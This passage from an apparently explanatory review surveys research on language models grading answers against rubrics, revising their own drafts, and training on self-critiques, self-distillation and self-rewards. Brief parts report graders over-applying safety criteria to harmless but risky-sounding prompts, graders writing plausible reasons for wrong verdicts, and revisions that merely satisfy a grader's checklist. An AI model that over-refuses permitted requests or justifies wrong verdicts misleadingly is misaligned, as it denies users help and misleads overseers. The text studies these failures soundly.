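*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) tried to target the criteria at a grader's known weaknesses. The grader first chose the better answer in each of 1,985 pairs from RewardBench, where the correct choices are known. It then turned its wrong choices into questions of the form "If this condition applies, which response better satisfies this property?" *SESSE* grouped the questions into clusters and kept a varied selection from each. For a new pair, the grader picked the relevant clusters and answered each question with A, B or "not applicable", and the majority of its answers decided the choice.

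On 1,000 new pairs, excluding ties, all three graders were less accurate when they used separate questions than when they simply reasoned about the pair and chose. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 66.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 88.0% to 82.0% for Gemini Flash Lite. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 94.5% to 93.3%, which was not statistically significant. Better questions, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, didn't help Qwen. Its best accuracy was still 66.3%, so the difficulty seems to lie in applying the questions.

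These averages combine large gains and large losses. On one set of prompts that a model should refuse, explicit questions about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy as a grader from 75.9% to 91.5%. On prompts that sound risky but should be answered, accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms because the grader applied safety questions where they weren't relevant. A criterion can correct one bias and create the opposite one, especially if the grader must also decide when it applies.

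### One criterion at a time, and the halo effect

A grader can judge each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one. The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer affects the verdict on every criterion. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920. A fluent, friendly reply about ibuprofen might seem careful and so get credit for asking about other medicines, even if it never did.

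In September 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested both versions with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled datasets, including essays, chemistry answers and HealthBench replies. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, one per model and dataset, the two versions were equally accurate to within five points. Another seven were inconclusive.

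The other four were split evenly between the two methods. On essays by learners of English, judging the whole rubric at once raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Both models marked these essays much too harshly, but slightly less so when they saw the whole rubric. Judging the whole rubric at once lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. Judging each criterion separately took almost five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

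Switching between the versions changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, whereas repeating identical requests on a sample changed 14%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Seeing the rest of the rubric therefore affects the verdicts, but about as often for better as for worse. Accuracy figures can't show whether a halo effect caused the changes.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tests this more directly. Six cheaper models scored the same essays on five traits, both in one call and in five separate calls. Separate calls reduced the median correlation between trait scores, after accounting for overall essay quality and the grader's severity, from 0.31 to 0.16. The correlation fell for five of the six models. If it reflects shared errors, five scores from one call are equivalent to about 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls to about 3. This looks like a halo effect that separate calls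 reduce but don't remove.

Models may be no worse than people in this respect. On two sets of essays that trained human raters had also scored, the models' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters' ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 on the first set and from 0.53 to 0.59 on the second. The models had looked worse than people in an earlier comparison in the same study, but that comparison used different essays for each, so the question remains open.

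Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily make individual verdicts more accurate, because a grader's overall impression can help it judge each criterion. Good essays usually have good grammar, so a grader that is unsure about the grammar will often be right to follow its overall impression. However, doing so leads to errors on answers that are strong overall but have one serious gap, and a self-improving model most needs correct verdicts on those answers.

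Other comparisons of separate and joint calls have had conflicting results. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Separate calls lowered the average macro-F1 against human preferences by 0.2 points out of 100, or by 3.0 points when the graders also had to explain their verdicts. But *RubricEval* (2026), which tests whether graders can tell if an answer follows instructions, found separate calls more accurate.

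*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two graders on medical and scientific rubrics. Judging all the criteria together rather than separately lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient. The paper measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, not against people.

The strength of the grader seems a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the type of criterion. A small model may lose track of a long list that a newer one can handle in a single call. *PRIMEAPE* did use broad qualities while the other two used specific requirements, but the chemistry answers in the September comparison also had specific requirements, almost seven per answer on average, and the two versions were about equally accurate on them.

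### When criteria add accuracy

Criteria can help simply because they contain the right answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), twelve models graded six sets of answers to questions in subjects including mathematics and civics. When the graders had the official answer, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to their grading. With neither the answer nor the criteria, grading quality depended on how capable the grader was.

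This seems to conflict with the ASQA results, where graders always had the reference but still gained 12.5 to 21.25 points by judging the answer in parts rather than as a whole. A likely reason is that an ASQA reference contains several answers, and a grader judging the whole answer at once can miss that half of them are absent, which is less of a risk when there is one short official answer. Legal questions are closer to ASQA. *Thomson* (2026) describes a grader that derives separate criteria from an expert's answer to each question. A model's single overall score correlated at only 0.35 with the judgements of four legal experts, and the separate criteria closed most of the gap to the level of agreement among the experts.

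Separate criteria are most likely to improve grading accuracy when a good answer has several required parts and the list of those parts comes from a reliable source. A model's own list can help if the model is given varied answers and weak criteria are filtered out, but a generic list can be worse than none. Calling a capable grader separately for each criterion adds little accuracy on average.

### Showing what to fix

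Separate verdicts can help even when they don't make grading more accurate. A person can recheck one doubtful verdict without grading the whole answer again, and a split vote can reveal a hard case. When the questions in *SESSE* produced a tie for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its ordinary overall judgement was right on 69.5% of those pairs, compared with 94.5% of the others. The full set of questions took about 282 calls per pair, but the model did just as well with two questions per cluster as with ten.

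In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a grader's verdicts on separate criteria, along with its explanations, to revise a skill (a set of written instructions for an AI agent). The skill's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. The rise alone doesn't show that separate verdicts were necessary, because an overall mark with a good written critique might also have identified the problems.

The graders' explanations also need checking. Mikhailov and colleagues found that graders can write reasons that fit their verdicts even when people disagree with those verdicts. A model that revises its answer based on such an explanation could try to correct a fault that the answer never had.

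## Revising an answer against criteria without training

Revising an answer without training helps only if the comments on the first draft identify real faults and the model can fix them. Researchers have studied these two conditions separately by varying how much they tell the model about what is wrong.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same model $M$ for every step. The model writes a draft $y_0$ in response to a prompt $x$. A second instruction, $p_{\text{fb}}$, asks it for feedback on the draft, and a third, $p_{\text{refine}}$, asks it to rewrite the draft using that feedback. In later rounds the model also sees its earlier drafts and comments:

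$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, fb_0, \ldots, y_t, fb_t)$$

The cycle stops when the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. The instructions include examples of specific feedback that proposes a change. One program added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback was that the loop was slow and that a formula would give the sum directly, and the next draft used the formula.

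For some tasks, the feedback covered several aspects of the answer separately. When the model invented acronyms, it scored each one on qualities such as pronunciation, spelling and relation to the title, and the program kept the version with the highest total. This was useful because revision could make an acronym worse. In one case, the second version scored 17 out of 25 and the third only 12, because the third was harder to pronounce and spell.

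The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using 20–30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving school maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

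GPT-4 also produced the scores in the first four rows, so those gains may partly reflect its preferences. But when the researchers compared 150 pairs of conversational replies without knowing which reply was refined, they preferred the refined one in 48% of cases and the original in 20%.

Maths was the exception for all three main models. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths answers was that everything looked good, so it had nothing to revise. GPT-3.5 gained nothing on its own, but improved by 4.8 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

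Specific feedback usually led to higher scores than a general request for improvement, but the difference varied widely by task. On reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with a general request and 0 with no feedback. On making code faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, respectively.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in coding and maths. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. It therefore had less trouble following good feedback than producing it. Most of the bad feedback proposed the wrong repair, which is a different problem from failing to notice a fault.

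Later work supports the idea that better feedback alone produces better revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained the model that wrote the feedback and left the revising models unchanged. With Llama 2 7B as the critic, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the first draft in 81.1% of comparisons, up from 70.8%.

### Correcting reasoning without help

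Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and correct their answers without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, because it often changed correct answers to plausible wrong ones.

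Some of this damage came from the wording of the request. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which presumes that there are some. With a neutral instruction, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K after two rounds, or three questions out of 200. The safer conclusion is that reviewing their reasoning did not improve these models' accuracy and sometimes lowered it a lot.

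Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model revised only its wrong answers. When Huang, Chen and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

Revision also takes extra computation, which a model could instead use to generate more separate responses. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total. A majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

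In their experiment most relevant to criteria, Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The requirement to include all of them was clear only from the feedback, not from the original prompt. They added it to the first prompt and measured the share of concepts that the text included.

| First prompt | First draft | After the feedback loop |
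|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Asks for all the concepts | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Stating the requirement at the start worked better than seven calls to the model with the original prompt, and adding the revision loop to the better prompt made the result worse. When researchers give the model a criterion only after the first draft, they may therefore credit revision for an improvement that came from a clearer request.

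### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on a much wider range of work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and include essay questions from Korean universities, California bar exam questions, university maths and statistics, and problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Each problem has an average of 9.9 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria came from the institutions that set the questions, but for most problems, models wrote them from the question and a reference answer, and the researchers edited them. Experts with PhDs reviewed a sample of 854 criteria and judged 821 to be appropriate.

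GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones 90% of the time. The main score counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, so an answer that meets nine out of ten gets no credit.

The 34 models had five turns, a first answer and up to four revisions. There were four conditions:

- **Unaided:** the model was told to keep refining its answer or to stop if nothing was left to improve. It was not asked to write a critique first, as in Self-Refine.
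- **Criteria shown:** the model received the full list after its first answer but had to work out which criteria it had missed.
- **Failures named:** after each turn, the model received the criteria that GPT-4.1 had marked as not met.
- **Half the feedback:** the model could receive feedback on only half of the criteria and had to find any other faults itself.

The table gives the percentage of answers that met every criterion. The last three columns are for the fifth turn. The test with the full list covered only two models.

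| Model | First answer | Unaided | Criteria shown | Failures named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | – | 91.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

Without help, no model's score changed by more than 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.8 points amounts to 18 problems out of 1,000. Its answers met a smaller share of the criteria on average, down from 72.5% to 71.4%, so it completed a few more answers while making others worse. DeepSeek-R1's average share fell much further, from 44.8% to 34.5%. Its reasoning was 70% shorter in the second turn than in the first, and in an example from the third turn it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was fine.

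Some models improved on particular tasks despite these averages. On law questions, unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's strict score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved its answers to AIME 2024 competition maths problems, though it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. The 2023 finding that models can't correct their own reasoning therefore no longer holds for every model and task.

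When feedback from GPT-4.1 identified the failures, most of the larger models improved greatly. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision. The smallest models improved much less, so using feedback is a skill that some models lack.

GPT-5 met every criterion in 79.0% of its answers, which looks surprisingly low. Its answers met 81.1% of their criteria on average, so the ones that fell short met only about 10% of theirs. If the model had tried to repair those answers and missed a point or two, they would have met far more. It is more likely that some answers were empty or cut off, since the experiment limited output to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

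### Knowing the criteria and noticing the failures

Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that models can often repair an answer but struggle to identify what needs fixing. Their results make it possible to distinguish two reasons why a model misses a fault. It may not know about a requirement, or it may know the requirement and wrongly believe that its answer meets it. Showing the model the full list of requirements removes the first problem, and telling it which ones its answer fails removes both.

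| Model and condition | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criteria shown | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failures named | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, criteria shown | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, failures named | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

In the first revision, Gemini improved almost as much when given the full list of criteria as when told which ones its answer had failed, and LLaMA improved slightly more with the full list. Most of the early gain therefore came from learning what the answer had to contain. In later rounds, the models given the full list nearly stopped improving and fell behind those told their failures, probably because they didn't notice which criteria their answers still missed. Part of the difference could also be that the full-list instruction allowed the models to stop, while the other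 asked for another revision.

This account fits the test with half the feedback, in which models fixed most of what the feedback named and made little progress on the rest. In the ibuprofen example, telling a model that it left out a question about other medicines would probably get it to add that question, but wouldn't lead it to add the missing question about stomach ulcers.

### How much the criteria gave away

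The criteria may have supplied answers as well as pointing out faults. One biology question asks which three of eight combinations of species, traits and types of mimicry are correct. One of its criteria requires the response to list the right ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". A model that receives this criterion can copy the answer without understanding the biology.

Other criteria give away the method. In one probability problem, the task is to find the chance that a randomly jumping marble reaches a portal before a torch melts it. The criteria mention that the chance of escape is constant over certain ranges of positions and that the solution should set up equations for two of these ranges, which is a large part of the proof. By contrast, a criterion for a humanities essay requires the response to correctly identify the main phenomenon in a passage, but doesn't reveal what it is. The published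 results with criteria or named failures combine both kinds, so they can't show how much of the gain came from leaked solutions.

GPT-4.1 used the same list to produce both the feedback and the final score. If it wrongly accepted a criterion as met, the model revising the answer received no feedback on that criterion. A score of 98.4% therefore means that Claude Opus 4.1 could satisfy this grader on this list, not that 98.4% of the answers were good in every respect an expert would care about.

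RefineBench also lacks the comparison that Huang, Chen and colleagues recommend, in which the first prompt includes the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have reached 70% without revising if it had been given the criteria at the start. The benchmark does not compare a list of criteria with an overall critique, and it does not test criteria that the model writes itself. Its results show that information about the requirements is very valuable, but not whether splitting that information into separate criteria matters.

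Correcting a wrong answer looks much harder when the feedback doesn't contain the right one. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a worked solution if there was one, to explain what had gone wrong. A filter removed the final answer from its explanation.

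With this feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But on AIME even the best models remained 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to use clear and accurate feedback.

The two studies are compatible. A model can easily add a missing point to an essay once someone has named it, so the main obstacle is noticing the omission. With a faulty derivation, the model may fail to find the error, and it may also be unable to do the reasoning needed to fix it.

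### Newer models

The published RefineBench results include no models released after 2025. Tests of newer models use other tasks, so they can show whether the pattern persists but not how much it has changed.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make the closest comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts. One type of error removed a crucial detail, for example by turning a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

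| Model and task | Errors fixed unaided | Errors fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Feedback still helped both models, and the weaker one gained more. Gemini 3 Flash scored high without feedback, but it was correcting text by other models, so its scores don't show that it can find most of its own mistakes. Errors planted in a strong answer are also likely to be easier to notice than a gap in the reviser's own knowledge. The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because the automatic grader's verdicts agreed only weakly with human verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem.

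Results for unaided revision on reasoning and code are mixed. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that adding an explicit self-critique step improved revision in most settings, especially for weaker models. Individual corrections were unreliable, but a majority vote over several revised answers helped cancel out the bad ones. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B and the coding model CWM predicted their programs' output and then revised the programs. Without extra training for this procedure, both scored lower than when they wrote the program once. They often predicted the output wrongly and ignored the feedback.

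The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that unaided correction has some value when a model rechecks explicit, verifiable constraints, but less when it revisits open-ended reasoning. *CCTU* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to use software tools under complex constraints, with an automatic checker giving detailed feedback on violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected itself much better than the other models, but models often failed to fix certain kinds of violation despite this feedback. Longer reasoning helped some models and made others worse, apparently because the latter persisted with a wrong approach.

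Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a model that can't fix an error can still recognise a corrected answer. They gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the planted error. Gemini preferred the corrected version in 87.7% of cases when it had fixed the same error unaided, but in only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A model that grades answers is therefore more likely to misjudge the errors it most needs help with.

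## Training on answers the model revised itself

To turn a revision into a lasting improvement, a training program can pair the original prompt with the revised answer, leave out the first draft and the critique, and fine-tune the model on the pair. If $x$ is the prompt and $y'$ is the revised answer, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y'_t$ is the $t$-th token of the revision. The model wrote $y'$ with the critique in its context, but it now has to learn to produce the same text from $x$ alone. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a reinforcement-learning version of this idea and describes it as compiling away the need for feedback.

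### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* to make a model less harmful. In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then asked to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking. Fine-tuning uses only the user's request and the new answer.

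The researchers wrote 16 principles of this kind, and the program picked one at random for each revision. It collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. A model had written about three quarters of the prompts. The training data also included ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. Crowdworkers found the trained model less harmful than the one that had written the revisions, but also less helpful.

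In one side experiment, using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. In another, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference for large models, although critiques did help small ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. A plain request to remove harmful content therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. But many of the principles expressed the same general concern, so these results are weak evidence about criteria for different qualities.

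Small models can fail to find the problem in an answer or fail to fix it. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 mostly failed to notice the harm in their answers, while Llama 3.1 often noticed it but only added warnings to the harmful advice. Fine-tuning on such revisions would teach a model to give harmful advice with warnings attached.

Training on revised answers can also teach faults that no principle covers. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, then trained the model on GPT-4o's choices between pairs of answers. Attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, and its helpfulness score fell by 9.8%. The trained model sometimes repeated its polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang blames repeated emojis in the revisions, but did not retrain the model on cleaned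 data to confirm this.

### Multifaceted Self-Refinement

In *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models critique their own answers on three facets instead of harmfulness alone. Their method, MuSeR, is meant to make a model identify what a user has left out, who the user is and what could go wrong.

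The method starts by generating queries. A program randomly picks values for seven attributes: the user's role, location, disease and purpose, how clear the purpose is, how complete the details are, and whether the language is formal. The researchers set the probabilities so that 70% of the users are patients and 80% of the queries lack details. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, then turns each combination into a query. It wrote 100,000 queries for about $14.

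Suppose the program draws a patient in the rural United States who has gout, clearly wants treatment advice, gives few details and writes informally. DeepSeek-V3 might write, "gout's back in my big toe, can i take ibuprofen till it calms down". This query and the answers are invented, but they follow the published instructions. The model being improved replies, "Yes. NSAIDs are a first-line therapy for acute gouty arthritis. Take 400 mg three times a day with food."

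The same model then critiques this answer three times, with a different instruction for each facet.

| Facet | What the model has to check | Possible critique |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Whether the answer asks for important missing information, with 11 kinds to consider | "We should ask the user about kidney disease, stomach ulcers and blood thinners." |
| Communication | Whether the wording and level of detail suit this user | "We should replace 'NSAIDs' and 'acute gouty arthritis' with plain words." |
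| Safety | Whether the answer deals with emergencies, other risks and people at higher risk | "We should warn that a hot, swollen joint with a fever may be infected." |

If a facet needs no changes, the model writes "N/A". In the final step, the model receives the query, its answer and the critiques, with an instruction to revise the answer. The revision might read: "Ibuprofen often helps with gout, but it isn't safe for everyone. Do you have kidney disease, have you ever had a stomach ulcer, and do you take blood thinners? If you have a fever, see a doctor today, because an infected joint can look like gout."

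Each training example consists of the query, the reasoning and the revised answer, in that order. The reasoning is what the model wrote before its first answer, followed by the critiques, which are joined by words such as "First" and "Next". The model therefore learns to go through the checks before it answers, which may help it with queries unlike those in the training data.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which the model continued from the extended reasoning to a new answer without being explicitly asked to revise the old one. The new answers often did not address the critiques. Qwen3-32B scored 60.9% on HealthBench after training on these answers, compared with 63.8% after training on explicitly revised ones.

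### The teacher's share of the gain

Before the self-critique began, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on answers that GPT-oss-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, gave to the synthetic queries. The table shows HealthBench scores in per cent, with scores on the hard subset in brackets.

| Model | Base | After the teacher's answers | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 46.1 (12.0) | 56.6 (31.5) | 63.8 (43.1) |
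| Qwen3-14B | 43.9 (11.2) | 55.9 (30.5) | 61.8 (40.9) |
| OpenPangu-7B | 29.8 (0.0) | 53.0 (26.4) | 55.5 (31.5) |

Training on the teacher's answers accounts for 10.5 of the 17.7 points that Qwen3-32B gained. The other 7.2 points came from self-refinement, which raised its score from 56.6% to 63.8%. This gain is harder to explain as imitation, because the teacher scored only 57.6%.

Self-refinement also added six more passes through a training set, though, and no model was given that extra training on the teacher's answers instead. There is also no score for self-refinement without the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how much Qwen3-32B could have improved from its own critiques alone.

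The 7B model gained only 2.5 points from self-refinement. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the critiques, which would fit RefineBench, where small models had trouble with feedback. But OpenPangu is from a different model family and had just gained 23.2 points from the teacher, so size may not be the only reason.

The final Qwen3-32B scored 19.4 points higher than its base version on HealthBench's criteria for context awareness. In one conversation, a user lists a 13-year-old's vaccinations, mentions a mild rash after a tetanus shot and asks about the next dose. OpenAI's o3 answered as if the shot had caused the rash, while the trained Qwen model's response included questions about how long the rash had lasted and whether anyone had treated it.

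The model's score for communication quality fell, even though communication was one of the three facets. Zhou and colleagues think that the answers became more complete but less concise. This is likely, because the critique instructions for decision-making and safety mostly ask for additions, and rubric scores tend to favour longer answers. The comparison is with the base model, so the teacher's answers may also have contributed to the drop.

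### What the facets contributed

To find out which facets mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained Qwen3-32B again.

| Critiques used | HealthBench | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| All three facets | 63.8 | 43.1 |
| Without decision-making | 61.1 | 36.7 |
| Without communication | 62.0 | 41.9 |
| Without safety | 63.4 | 43.0 |
| None (teacher's answers only) | 56.6 | 31.5 |

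Asking for missing information was clearly the most useful facet, especially on the hard conversations. Removing the safety critiques lowered the score by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. This doesn't show that the critiques are useless, because the decision-making instruction already includes a question about missing information that could make an answer unsafe, and it may have caught many of the same problems.

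The three losses on the full benchmark add up to 4.9 points, but self-refinement as a whole gained 7.2. The remaining 2.3 points may reflect overlap between the facets, since one can partly make up for the loss of another. They could also come from revising the answers at all, regardless of the critique's content.

A comparison with unstructured self-refinement would help to settle this. The same model would write three general critiques of each answer, revise the answer and train on the result, using the same queries and amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues report no such run. Their appendices contain the instructions and training settings, but the only alternative form of refinement they tested still used the three facets. MuSeR is therefore good evidence that training on revised answers can make a model outperform its teacher, but it leaves open whether dividing the critique into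 facets contributed.

Even if critiques of separate facets beat general critiques, the gain could come from the information in the instructions rather than from dividing it up, as with RefineBench. People chose the facets and spelled out what to look for, including current medicines, pregnancy, test results and access to healthcare. Another run with all of this in a single instruction would test whether dividing it up helps.

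The instructions also resemble HealthBench, the benchmark used for all the published scores. The safety instruction is to check whether an answer to an emergency gives urgent guidance in its first lines, much like the criterion on emergency help in HealthBench's haemophilia case. HealthBench's themes also include emergencies and asking for missing context. The gains may well be real improvements for patients, but a blind comparison by doctors would be much stronger evidence.

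### Plain revision compared with criteria

Two other experiments come closer to the missing comparison. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) revised Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 254 HealthBench queries without any training, and scored the revised answers against the physicians' rubrics.

| Guidance for the revision | Gain in points |
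|---|---|
| General critique, no rubric | 5.5 |
| Rubric written by GPT-4o | 6.7 |
| Rubric based on retrieved medical sources | 9.2 |
| Physicians' rubric | 15.2 |

GPT-4o's rubric was only 1.2 points better than a general critique. The larger gains came from outside information, and the physicians' rubric had an unfair advantage because it was also used to score the answers.

*SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) did include training. Llama 3 70B answered thousands of general prompts using several methods, and the researchers fine-tuned six smaller models on each set of answers. In the SPRI method, the 70B model first wrote principles for each prompt, then revised its answer until a separate critic model approved it or it reached the revision limit. The scores below are averages over the six models and two collections of prompts on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common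 misconceptions.

| Training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 52.8% |
| Plain self-refinement | 53.9% |
| Guided by six general principles | 53.9% |
| SPRI, principles written for each prompt | 56.5% |

SPRI beat plain self-refinement in all 12 pairings of model and prompt collection, by 0.7 to 5.2 points. This is the best evidence here that specific criteria produce better training data. But SPRI also used the extra critic and more computation, so the two methods still didn't have equal resources. The methods differed less on five other benchmarks, and Zhan and colleagues had expected SPRI to do best on tests of rejecting falsehoods.

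Even the best of the training methods compared can also leave a model worse than it was before training. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 66.1% on TruthfulQA before fine-tuning and at most 58.0% afterwards.

### Learning without a written revision

Fine-tuning on a revision gives the model no indication of which words fixed the problem. Self-distillation, a newer approach, can do so. The model answers a prompt, and the program then calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had also seen some helpful context $c$, such as a critique or a rubric:

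$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the gout example, a rubric that mentions blood thinners might make the model less likely to begin with "Yes". $A_t$ would then be negative for that word, and training would make the model less likely to begin with it even without the rubric. GRPO, by contrast, gives every word in an answer the same advantage.

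In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the model is told only whether its answer was right or wrong, and then writes a new version. Training on these revisions produces a model that revises its answers at great length. Self-distillation then transfers the improvement to its ordinary answers.

The form of the feedback can matter a great deal, however. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. Average accuracy reached 35.8% with a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt, 30.6% with a reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The reference solution lowered the probability of almost every word in the model's attempts, even correct ones, because it was phrased differently. A critique containing only "This step is correct" had a similar effect, so the critic had to copy out the correct steps. The accuracy figures come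 from 30 test problems, and each is the best result from several points in training. The critic was also a larger model that had seen the solutions, so the model had outside help.

In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rubrics as the context and included a control that most rubric experiments lack. They trained Qwen3-8B with rubrics of varying quality and averaged its scores on six tests, mostly of scientific reasoning.

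| Rubric used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 |
| Same generic rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| Rubric from a different question | 70.0 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 70.2 |
| Full rubric for the question | 70.6 |

Training with a rubric written for a different question gained 4.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the right rubric. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model compensated for bad rubrics by using the reference answer, but in their description of this training stage, the model receives only the question and the rubric. Perhaps any list of requirements makes the model work more carefully, and training preserves that habit. Whatever the reason, a gain after training with criteria is weak evidence that the model learned what the criteria required, unless a control with irrelevant criteria gains much less.

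## Reinforcement learning with the model as its own grader

A model that trains on its own revisions can learn only from the corrections it managed to write. Reinforcement learning instead needs just a score for each answer, so a model that can grade answers can produce its own training signal.

### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each self-graded round then had four steps:

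1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It marks every answer out of 5 three times, and the program averages the marks.
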